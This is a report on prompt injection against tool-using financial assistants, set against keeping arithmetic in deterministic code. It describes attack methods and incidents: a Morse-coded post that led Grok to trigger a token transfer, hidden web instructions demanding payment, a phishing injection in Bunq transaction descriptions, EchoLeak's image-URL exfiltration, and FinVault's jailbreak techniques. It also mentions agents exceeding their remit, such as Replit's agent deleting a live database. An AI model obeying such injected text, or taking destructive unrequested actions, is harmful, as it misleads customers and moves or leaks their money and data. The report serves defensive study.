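# Prompt injection in tool-using language-model assistants, and keeping calculation outside the model as a defence

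## How a tool-using assistant works and how text can steer it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one short piece (a token) at a time. A tool-using assistant connects such a model to other software, such as a database, a payment system, a calculator, or a web browser. In banking and trading, a customer can ask the assistant a question in ordinary words and get an answer from live records, or have it set up a transaction.

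A tool-using assistant reads a lot of text that neither its user nor its operator wrote, such as emails, web pages, invoices and the reference lines that strangers type on incoming payments. Prompt injection is text that acts as an instruction when it should not, whether it is material the model should treat as data or a user's input meant to override the developer's rules. In finance, the result can be a wrong number or a wrong payment. One proposed defence has the model interpret the question but leaves the arithmetic to a deterministic engine, which is ordinary software that always returns the same result for the same inputs. The protection this gives depends on how text moves through the assistant.

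### One request from start to finish

Suppose a bank's customer has a car loan with an outside finance company and asks the bank's assistant what it would cost to pay the loan off in 30 days. The bank's developers have written system instructions covering what the assistant may discuss and which tool it should use for each task. They have also supplied definitions of the tools. One tool searches the customer's stored documents, and another calculates a settlement figure from a balance, an annual interest rate and a number of days.

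The model can't run either of them. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, and the surrounding software carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for that company's models, describes five steps. The application sends the model a request along with a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the code, then sends a second request that includes the result. The model returns either a final answer or another tool call, which the application handles in the same way.

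The car-loan question takes two rounds. First the model outputs a call to the document search, and the bank's software runs the search, which returns a letter from the finance company giving a balance of £8,000 and an annual rate of 6 per cent. Next the model takes the values that the settlement function needs from the question and the letter, a step called parameter extraction. It outputs a call with the values 8,000, 6 and 30. The function calculates 30 days' simple interest (£8,000 × 0.06 × 30/365 = £39.45), adds it to the balance and returns £8,039.45. The model then writes the customer a sentence or two that includes this number.

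The model never has access to the settlement function's code. As Anthropic explains, it receives only the schema (the formal description of the function's inputs) and the result. Text in the letter therefore cannot change the formula.

The letter stays in the model's input after the model has used it, because each new request includes the history. In OpenAI's weather example, the application sends back the tool definition, the original prompt, the model's tool call and the tool's output together. When the model writes its answer to the customer, its input therefore still contains the finance company's letter as well as the bank's instructions. With some tools, the bank would not see the text before the model does. Anthropic, for instance, runs web search on its own servers and normally feeds the results back to the model before any response reaches the application.

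### One sequence of tokens

Developers work with separate messages, but the model receives them as a single string. OpenAI (2025) published Harmony, the format on which it trained its open-weight gpt-oss models. Each message starts with a marker and a header that names a role, and ends with another marker. The five roles, in the order of precedence used when instructions conflict, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. In the worked example, the instructions, the tool definitions, a question about the weather, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's result follow one another without a break.

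Laid out in the same way, the car-loan request looks like this by the time the model starts on its answer:

| Piece, in order | Role | Who determined the content |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions and tool definitions | System or developer | The bank |
| The question | User | The customer |
| Call to the document search | Assistant | The model |
| The letter | Tool | The finance company, or anyone able to pass for it |
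| Call to the settlement function | Assistant | The model, drawing on the question and the letter |
| £8,039.45 | Tool | The bank's own code |

The letter and the settlement figure both count as tool output, although the bank's software computed the figure and a stranger could have written the letter.

The string contains markers that separate commands from data, but nothing enforces them. The markers are tokens like all the others, and a model's tendency to act on them comes from training. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent role tags internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a given token. Because the words never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the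 tag. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in each of several models, with the users' messages moved under the tool tag. If the tag determined how the model represented the text, the classifier should have identified those messages as tool output. Instead, it put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 per cent, and the probability of "tool" never rose above 20 per cent.

On this account, a model infers who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. The classifier's reading also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent when the injected command scored as least like a user's to 70 per cent when it scored as most like one.

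The classifier work covers four models of moderate size and does not show that most injections succeed. In a separate test of 100 attempts, plain injected commands worked 0 to 2 per cent of the time on all but one model, where they worked 26 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates to models recognising familiar attacks, which is a weaker protection than tracking where text came from because an unfamiliar attack matches no known pattern.

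### Direct and indirect injection, control flow and data flow

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, use a compact notation that helps to keep the terms apart. Slightly simplified, it is

T = A(S, U, H, C)

where A is the assistant, S the system instructions, U the user's query, H the history of earlier calls and results, and C the content that comes in from outside. The output T is either nothing or a tool call, and a tool call is a pair: a function f and its arguments.

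Untrusted content is any text or value that someone other than the user or the operator may have written. Most of C is untrusted content, including the letter from the finance company. The "happy birthday" that an aunt types on a transfer is also untrusted, even though it is in the bank's own records.

In direct injection, the user is the attacker and the attack is in U, as when a customer asks the assistant to drop the bank's house style and reply in rhyme. In indirect injection, the user is innocent and the attack is in C, as when the letter contains a line asking any software that reads it to reply in rhyme.

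Control flow means which tools the assistant calls, and in what order. For the car loan it is "search the documents, then compute the settlement". Data flow means which values pass from one step to the next, such as the 8,000 passed from the letter into the function's balance field. An attack can do harm without changing control flow. Ying and colleagues describe a user who asks the assistant to message a particular person, and an injection that substitutes another recipient. The assistant still uses the same email tool, so a check on which tool ran would not detect the attack. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, add that injected text can affect how the model interprets the results of earlier calls. The answer can then be wrong even if the right function ran on the right values.

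Studies report the danger as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal as the study defines it. If the letter's hidden line produces a rhyming answer in 7 conversations out of 100, the rate is 7 per cent. Studies define the goal differently. In their file-stealing tests, Ye and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the assistant uploaded the file. Dong and colleagues measured how often models copied protected personal details into a proposed tool call, though nothing was sent. Their rates ranged from 20.8 to 75.0 per cent across five model configurations and can't be compared with a rate for completed thefts.

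The choice of attack matters just as much. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, Ying and colleagues tried seven styles of indirect injection on an assistant with no defence. Six succeeded between 2 and 4 per cent of the time, and the seventh succeeded 45 per cent of the time. A defence that lowers the success rate can also reduce utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant completes correctly. One off-the-shelf detector held the seventh attack below 4 per cent, but it cut utility from 85 to 40 per cent when no attack was under way.

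In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 abandoned a translation because the text to be translated contained a competing request. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), though a Twitter user had already used the phrase that May. At that stage most people assumed the attacker would be the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker is someone else, and gave the first systematic account of it. The routes they describe include web pages retrieved by a search, emails that an assistant processes automatically, and text that users copy from a website and paste in themselves. The harms they list range from data theft to false summaries of documents, and they demonstrated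 attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on applications they had built for the purpose. They argued that when a model works on retrieved text, processing that text comes close to running code written by a stranger.

### Why databases have a remedy that models lack

Willison immediately compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack that also exploits the confusion of data with code. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. An insecure website inserts whatever a visitor types, such as a username, directly into an SQL query. If the entry contains the punctuation that closes a quoted value, the database can treat the rest of the entry as a further command. In Willison's example, the command deletes a table.

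The remedy is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately. The programmer's text alone determines the command's structure, and the placeholder can hold only a value, so the database looks up whatever the visitor types as a username and does not run it as a command.

Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with instructions in one parameter and named blocks of data in another. OpenAI already had an editing model with separate fields for the instruction and the input, but injections in the input field still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that parameterised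 prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

On 8 December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discussed the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, mainly to warn against relying on it. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a fix can address the root cause by keeping them separate. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". In one of his examples, a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. No setting makes the model incapable of acting on that line, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

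David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program. If they can't fix the language model, it is sensible to assume that anyone who gets text in front of it may gain the use of its tools, and to put the limits in the ordinary software around it. Where the remaining risk is too great, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

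Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens (the lists of numbers that stand for them inside the model), so that data is represented differently from instructions from the first layer onward. Models with this change score better on a test of separation, even without special safety training. This is real progress, but it doesn't enforce the separation as a parameterised query does, because how the later layers use the distinction still depends on training. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, still described prompt injection as unsolved because the input is one token sequence, with no reliable way to enforce privilege within it (Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

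The output side has something closer to a parameterised query. The settlement function takes three numbers, and the bank's software can refuse any call in which the balance is not a number. The developers have to enforce this themselves because, as OpenAI points out for gpt-oss, putting a schema in the prompt influences the output but doesn't guarantee that it conforms. Once they enforce it, no sentence from the letter can reach the calculator as a balance. But the check covers only form, so it accepts an interest rate of 16 as readily as a rate of 6. Dong and colleagues separate syntactic validity, which means that a call fits the tool's interface, from semantic authorisation, which means that the operation and its values are permissible for the task.

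### Four places where a figure can go wrong

The correct answer to the car-loan question was £8,039.45. An error can come from the source data, the choice of calculation, the values the model passes to it, or the wording of the result.

First, someone can alter the source data. If they change the balance in the letter to £8,600, the settlement function returns £8,642.41, even though every later step works correctly. This is information injection, which means planting false but ordinary-looking facts where an assistant will read them. A filter that looks for instructions won't catch it, because the attack doesn't need a hidden command.

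The choice of calculation is part of control flow. Suppose the bank also offers a function that adds up the remaining instalments, and the loan has 24 of them left at £355 each. If the model calls that function instead, the customer sees £8,520, which is the correct total of the instalments but not the figure they asked for.

The model can also put the wrong values in a call. If it has the true letter and chooses the right function but enters a rate of 16 per cent, the result is £8,105.21. OpenAI advises developers to use code to supply any arguments the application already knows, rather than have the model fill them in. For one of the bank's own loans, the code would supply the balance and the rate. For a loan from an outside company, the bank may have no record except the letter, in which case the model has to supply the numbers from it.

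The model's last step is to word the answer. The function has returned £8,039.45, and the model writes its reply with the finance company's letter still in its input. It can swap two digits, omit the condition that the figure holds only for payment in 30 days, or add a recommendation that came from the letter and that the bank never made. The customer sees only this reply, not the correct figure in the bank's logs. Greshake and colleagues described the model as an easily manipulated layer between people and the information they asked for, and one on which people may rely too much.

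## What injected text has done to financial and other assistants

Most of the evidence on prompt injection in finance comes from researchers' tests. Attackers have also planted injected text on live websites, and in May 2026 one attacker used injected text to take cryptocurrency worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000. That theft shows that an attack worked once, against one service. Researchers can measure how often attacks succeed, but only under conditions they choose. In both tests and real attacks, the outcome depends on what the attacker could write and what the assistant could do after reading it.

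Prompt injection is one of several families of attacks on financial AI. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort the attacks into seventeen subtypes, including corrupting the data a fraud detector learns from and using deepfakes to pass identity checks. They place prompt injection in the stage after a system goes live, when language models handle text in everyday work.

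*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security of assistants that make payments and trades. It describes twelve routes by which a fault in one layer can cause harm in another. For example, an injected instruction can lead to an unauthorised token transfer. Confirmed incidents or experiments support some routes, and the survey marks others as more speculative. It also grades assistants by how much they can do alone. A level 0 assistant only advises, and people take every action. At level 3, the assistant manages the money, and people set only the goals and constraints.

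### The Grok and Bankr transfer

Bankr is a cryptocurrency service whose bot, Bankrbot, carries out payments that people request in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X, so it had a wallet, which nobody at xAI administered. On 4 May 2026 Bankrbot reported that it had sent three billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to an outside address.

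CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* give broadly the same account of the exploit. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a membership token, which expanded what Bankr allowed the wallet to do, then posted a payment instruction in Morse code on X. Grok decoded the message in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner.

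The attacker could write only a public post, and Grok needed no payment tool because its reply triggered a program that had one. At the order boundary, where software outside the model accepts or refuses a payment, Bankr's system relied on which account had sent the request and ignored who had composed the words. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored replies from Grok for this reason, but the developers dropped that block when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger one.

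Reports give the same number of tokens but different values for them. BeInCrypto gives both $150,000 and $174,000, and CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives $150,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database lists headlines with each of those two figures. Bankr's developer said that 80 per cent of the funds came back. A group of token holders disputes that the return was friendly, saying the attacker offered the money only after they had obtained his personal details. If the attacker keeps the remaining 20 per cent, the lasting loss is about $30,000 to $40,000.

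The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, and Bankr's team confirmed in a post quoted by BeInCrypto that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue the instruction. The use of Morse code is less certain, because the attacker deleted the original message and the claim rests on what people wrote on X at the time.

Assistants have also lost money without any injection. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compares the Bankr transfer with the case of Lobstar Wilde, an agent that sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Its operator put the loss at about $450,000, some 1,400 times the request, and the incident was recorded as an error. In both cases, a cap on the amount or a list of approved recipients could have caught the payment, regardless of why the agent made it.

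Most harm from tool-using assistants, or agents, seems to involve no attacker. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 public reports of incidents involving agents. They rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the cause blamed for the incident. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, which was used for both development and the public site.

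Five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent in the controls. For every model, the rebuilt incidents without an attacker caused more harm than the rebuilt injections. A filter that looks for injected instructions cannot stop such incidents. However, public reports are not a fair sample, because a deleted database is hard to overlook, while the victim of a phishing message may never trace it back to an assistant.

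### Hidden instructions on live websites

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns the security company found on public websites. Mascellino (2026) reported the findings under the same title in Infosecurity Magazine on 6 July.

In the first campaign, an attacker disguised a web page as documentation for a piece of Python software and claimed that developers had to buy a $3 licence key to clear an error. The attacker repeated the demand in text placed off-screen and in the metadata that search engines read. An assistant trying to fix a user's code could therefore mistake the payment for a routine step. The page offered a card-payment link and code for sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. Anyone who paid in ether received a fake key.

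Zscaler does not show that any assistant paid. The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the one requested on the page, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used it in earlier attacks. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* likewise reports no payment of the small sum. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* states that the campaigns caused financial losses, which goes beyond Zscaler's evidence. Card payments would not appear in the wallet's records, so those records can't rule out that an assistant paid.

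Zscaler built a test agent that could browse the web and make payments without a spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models tested: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, since a few dollars can escape fraud alerts and fit within an assistant's spending limit. A limit that would have stopped the Bankr transfer would still allow this payment.

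The second campaign tried to influence what assistants recommend. A site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct language models to treat the site as DeBank's official address and rank it first. When Zscaler supplied the real DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also covers injections seen on the open web.

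### Bunq and EchoLeak

The online bank Bunq has more than 20 million customers, and its app has an assistant that answers questions about their accounts. The security firm Blue41 tested the assistant, and *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 29 April 2026) describes the result. Anyone who pays a Bunq customer can write in the payment's description field. The testers sent a €0.02 transfer with an injection in that field.

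The attack took effect only when the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions. The assistant fetched the records, and the description entered the model's input along with the amounts and dates. The reply contained a phishing message that posed as a request from the bank to log in again.

For this attack the assistant needed only the abilities of a level 0 adviser. The attack was dangerous because the message appeared inside the bank's own app, in the words of its own assistant, which could refer to the customer's real transactions. Bunq already had filters that could catch a crude injection with high confidence, but the testers had written theirs to resemble ordinary transaction data. This was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme describe no theft from a customer. They say that they and the bank later confirmed that the bank's fixes worked.

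One recommendation is to withhold a field from the model unless the task needs it. That would protect a customer who wants only a total, since software can add up amounts without reading descriptions. It would not protect a customer who asks what a particular gift cost, because the assistant has to read the descriptions to find the gift.

EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could bring that email into the model's input together with confidential material. Text in the email led Copilot to put some of that material into the address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser then sent the material to the attacker when it tried to load the image, without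 anyone having to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that it had affected no customers.

With Copilot, as with Grok and Bunq's assistant, the harm came from the reply itself, because a browser, another program or a trusting customer would act on it. Copilot did not have to call a tool to send data.

### Simulated banks and wallets

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, uses repeatable tasks to measure how often attacks succeed. In its banking tasks, the assistant can read a customer's transactions and send money. Each attack test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and places the injection in data that the assistant will read while working for the user. Software checks separately whether the assistant completed each task. Runs without an injection measure how well the assistant completes users' tasks when it is not under attack.

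*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a banking test in which the user asks how much they spent on a New Year's gift for a friend. The assistant fetches the recent transactions, including a payment of 200 described as a New Year gift and an incoming payment of 10 whose description contains the injection. The injected text instructs the assistant to send money to an unknown account and to include the name of the user's music-streaming service. With no defence, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, completed the user's task and also followed the injection, so the run counts as both a completed legitimate task and a successful attack. Checking the figure the user asked for would not have revealed the attack.

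Newer models resist more of these attacks. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) includes a small test in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each operated a cryptocurrency wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained indirect injections. Both models ignored a fake trading pool and a fake invoice that carried an attacker's address. Opus also refused a malicious token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership. By its own report, Haiku tried to comply with both, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked the calls.

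Both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (a service for moving tokens between blockchains) described in documentation they had read. A list of approved recipients, enforced outside the model, blocked the deposit. Each model attempted each task only once, so the test can't give a reliable rate. The models knew they were working on a research network, which may have made them more careful than they would be with real money.

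### FinVault

In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger test around financial rules, with 31 scenarios based on regulatory cases. Each scenario has permission checks, an audit log and a database that the assistant can change. The scenarios fall into six groups: credit and lending, insurance, securities and investment, payments and settlement, compliance and anti-money-laundering, and risk management. The researchers defined 107 vulnerabilities across the scenarios, such as a way to obtain a fraudulent approval or bypass an authorisation check.

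They attacked each vulnerability with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks, and added 107 legitimate requests to measure false alarms. In their scheme, two of the techniques count as prompt injection, namely commands in the form of structured data and instructions to override the rules. Four are jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its restrictions through role play, gradual persuasion, encoded text or a hypothetical scenario. In the last two, the attacker poses as someone in authority or applies emotional pressure.

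Across ten models, the average attack success rate ranged from 6.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0 per cent for Qwen3-Max. Role play worked best, averaging 33 per cent across the models, and encoded text worked worst, at 21 per cent. These averages understate what a persistent attacker could achieve, because one success is enough. At least one of the eight techniques succeeded on 92 of the 107 vulnerabilities with Qwen3-Max, and on 28 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest count, 22, although its average success rate was slightly higher than Haiku's.

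The researchers also tried three separate models as detectors. The best, Llama Guard 4, caught 61 per cent of the attacks and flagged 30 per cent of the legitimate requests.

The highest rate in any group was 65.2 per cent, for Qwen3-Max on insurance, and the lowest was 2.7 per cent, for both Claude models on credit. Yang and colleagues suggest that insurance work leaves more room for discretion, and so for persuasion, whereas credit decisions follow clearer rules. That explanation is plausible, but the grouping is weak evidence for it, because the paper lists an insurance-claim review and a money-laundering analysis under credit.

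FinVault's attacks all arrive as requests from the user, so its rates cover direct injection but not indirect attacks like the one on Bunq's assistant. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o came out in 2024. The results are better evidence of how widely models differed than of how often a current assistant would fail.

### Altered values in compliance documents

FinVault mainly tests for forbidden actions, while *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) examines the content of documents that models write. In that study, five models turned six kinds of industrial paperwork, including chemical safety sheets, suppliers' quotes and shipping manifests, into structured records or summaries, a task similar to parameter extraction.

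The researchers put injected text either inside the source document or at the end of the prompt. They used it to try to make the model override its instructions, break the required format, or omit, falsify or leak information. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 attempts, or 65.1 per cent. The success rate was 73.2 per cent for text at the end of the prompt and 57.0 per cent for text in the document.

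Falsification was the most successful aim in every task, succeeding in 74 to 97 per cent of attempts, and it never failed with GPT-4o. A Claude Sonnet model, which Watson and colleagues call version 4.6 in one place and version 5 in another, followed 45 per cent of the falsification attempts but no more than 5 per cent of the attempts at any other aim. They suggest that a request to change a wrong value looks like something an ordinary user would ask for, so it is less suspicious than text telling the model to abandon its instructions.

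The overall rate depends heavily on which models were tested. Three of the five were small open-weight models on which more than 80 per cent of attacks succeeded, while the Claude model's overall rate was 10.7 per cent. The source documents were synthetic, and the researchers detected success by searching each output for known signs of the attack. The text at the end of the prompt also poses a difficulty, because a model has little way of telling it from a genuine correction by the user, which it should follow. The attempts hidden in documents are closer to the threat a bank would face from a supplier's invoice or a lender's letter.

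### Actions, disclosures, advice and numbers

A deterministic engine is directly relevant only to attacks that change a number. The table sorts the cases by what the attacker changed or tried to change, and by how close each case was to real-world use.

| What changed | Attack in the wild | Demonstration on a working product | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | Bankr's token transfer; the $3 licence page, with no payment shown | – | Payments for the fake licence by 4 of 26 models; the AgentDojo transfer; the fake-bridge deposit; FinVault's fraudulent approvals |
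| A disclosure | – | EchoLeak | The subscription name in the AgentDojo transfer; FinVault's data leaks; leaks from compliance documents |
| A piece of advice | The fake DeBank site, with no victim shown | Bunq's phishing message | Two models' acceptance of the fake DeBank site |
| A number | – | – | Falsified values in compliance documents |

The only case in the last row comes from a laboratory, where the model was copying or summarising information rather than calculating. As with the altered loan letter, a calculation engine would not correct a falsified value, or a price that a trading agent took from false news. Correct arithmetic would not have blocked the Bankr transfer either, because the bot sent the tokens it had been asked to send. Lobstar Wilde's payment, the one real case with a wildly wrong amount, had no reported attacker.

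Attacks on numbers may seem scarce partly because people look for other kinds of attack. FinVault sorts its vulnerabilities into five types: bypassed permissions, broken compliance rules, leaked information, fraudulent approvals and evasion of audits. None of these is a wrong calculation. Victims are also less likely to notice a wrong calculation. Three billion missing tokens leave a public record, but a customer who receives a settlement figure that is £65 too high has no reason to question it unless someone recalculates it.

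## The case for keeping calculation outside the model

Developers first moved arithmetic out of language models because the models were bad at it. The earliest design described here dates from May 2022, four months before Willison proposed the name "prompt injection". Keeping calculation in separate software also gives some protection against injected text. As models get better at arithmetic, accuracy becomes a weaker reason for keeping calculation separate, but the security benefit doesn't change.

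### Calculators and written programs

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a design from AI21 Labs in which a router sends each request to the module best suited to it. Some modules are language models, and others are ordinary software, such as a calculator or a currency converter. For a sum posed in words, the language model only has to find the operation and the numbers, and the calculator computes the answer.

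Giving the model a calculator made a large difference at the time. GPT-3 on its own got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, 26 per cent of four-digit additions and 9 per cent of five-digit additions. Karpas and colleagues trained a model, using only single-digit examples, to extract the numbers and pass them to a calculator, and this system solved every test addition up to nine digits. Any errors in their experiments came from the model passing the wrong operation or numbers to the calculator. Such errors could be common, and accuracy fell to 16 per cent when they trained the model on numerals and tested it on numbers spelled out as words.

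In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave the model a larger role. Their program-aided language model writes a short program, which an interpreter runs. Asked how much of $23 is left after someone buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes code that multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23, and the interpreter returns 8. Using OpenAI's Codex, this method solved 72.0 per cent of a set of school word problems, compared with 65.6 per cent when Codex reasoned in prose. When the researchers replaced a number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits, the scores fell to 61.2 and 23.1 per cent. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the prose reasoning was almost the same with large numbers as with small ones, which suggests that the errors came from the arithmetic.

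Both designs take the arithmetic away from the model. In the MRKL design, programmers write the calculator in advance, while a program-aided model writes a new formula for each question. The interpreter can't check whether that formula is the right one. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the interpreter will run a wrong program as written.

### A fixed deposit in five stages

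*CIFQA*, short for "calculation-intensive financial query answering" (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026), uses functions written in advance to answer questions about fixed deposits. A fixed deposit is money that a customer leaves with a bank for an agreed term at an agreed interest rate.

Suppose a customer asks what a deposit of 100,000 rupees will be worth after one year. For illustration, the bank pays 7 per cent a year on that term and adds interest every quarter. The question goes through five stages:

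1. Routing: a model decides whether the question needs a calculation, an explanation of the bank's policy, or both. This one needs a calculation.
2. Parameter extraction: a model finds an amount of 100,000 rupees, a term of one year, and interest paid at the end.
3. Planning: a model selects the formula and sets out the steps, which are to find the rate and compound it over four quarters.
4. Deterministic execution: Python functions find the rate in a table, work out the dates, calculate the interest and apply rules such as tax deductions.
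5. Response: a model writes a reply containing the result.

The formula for the fourth stage is

A = P(1 + r/n)^(nt)

where P is the amount deposited, r the annual rate, n the number of times a year the bank adds interest, and t the number of years. With the values in the example,

A = 100,000 × (1 + 0.07/4)^4 = 100,000 × 1.0175^4 = 107,185.90 rupees.

The balance is 101,750.00 after the first quarter, 103,530.63 after the second, 105,342.41 after the third and 107,185.90 after the fourth. If the bank added interest only once, the final balance would be 107,000.00, and with monthly interest it would be 107,229.01. All three final balances look reasonable, so a customer would be unlikely to notice a mistake.

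### CIFQA's test

Financial experts wrote 126 queries for the test, of which 101 required intensive calculation. The researchers worked out those 101 answers by hand and checked them with spreadsheets. An answer had to be within one rupee of the correct figure, so even the assumed length of a year matters. Simple interest on the example deposit for 90 days is 1,726.03 rupees if the year has 365 days, but 1,721.31 if it has 366.

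| System | Accuracy on the 101 calculation queries |
|---|---|
| CIFQA with Llama-Scout-17B | 95.54% |
| CIFQA with Llama-70B | 89.60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked directly | 83.66% |
| Gemini 3, asked directly | 70.30% |
| CIFQA with Llama-8B | 68.81% |
| GPT-5.3, asked directly | 45.05% |

Across all 126 queries, CIFQA scored 90.87 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.90 per cent. The gap is smaller because CIFQA did worse on questions about policy and about patterns in the rate table. It scored 72 per cent on policy questions, while Claude answered all of them correctly.

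The 12-point lead on calculation queries is hard to interpret because the systems worked under different conditions. CIFQA used five stages, with prompts the researchers had refined on 21 development queries. The other models received each question in a single prompt, together with the formulas and rate tables. Parekh and colleagues give one account in which those models ran in their normal chat interfaces with access to tools, and another in which they had to answer without any external computation. If the second account is right, the test mostly compares models that had a calculator with models that did not.

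The scoring is also unclear. The two leading percentages correspond to 96.5 and 84.5 correct answers out of 101, which implies half marks, although the stated rules don't include any. Parekh and colleagues count every wrong number as an "arithmetic hallucination", even if the model multiplied correctly but took the wrong rate from the table.

The results for the three Llama models show how much still depends on the language model. All three used the same calculation functions, yet the system scored almost 27 points lower with the smallest model than with the best. That difference must come from the routing, extraction, planning or response stages.

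Parekh and colleagues also disabled individual parts of the engine. Without the rules for interest periods that cross from one year into the next, accuracy on the 25 queries that needed them was 48 per cent. The complete system lost 4.5 marks across all 101 queries, so it must have scored at least 82 per cent on those 25. Overall accuracy fell to 77 per cent without the rate lookup and to 85 per cent without the logic that divides a term into interest periods. Without the early-withdrawal rules, the system answered 10 of 13 relevant queries correctly, and without the exact day count it answered 8 of 9. Much of CIFQA's advantage therefore comes from having the bank's rules and rates in code, as well as from reliable multiplication.

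CIFQA's test measured accuracy, not resistance to attack. The researchers planted no instructions in queries or documents and reported no attack success rate. A "query sanitization" step appears in a figure caption, but the paper neither explains nor tests it.

### Accuracy as models improve

Newer models outperform the ones that CIFQA beat. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026) published a test in *Sketchpad* of 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 216 and Gemini 4 Argon answered 207. All three got every product right and made errors only in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, far more digits than a deposit calculation needs.

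Models do less well when they can't write out their working. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), without written reasoning most models get more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications right, but even the leading models can't do five-digit multiplication. An assistant set up to reply immediately could therefore get a calculation wrong.

The accuracy argument is also stronger for weaker models. *RusFinChain* (2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on financial problems in Russian. Their reasoning steps scored 0.654 out of 1 for agreement with the reference solution, but fewer than 30 per cent of their final numbers were correct. A bank that runs a small model on its own computers would have good reason to add a calculator.

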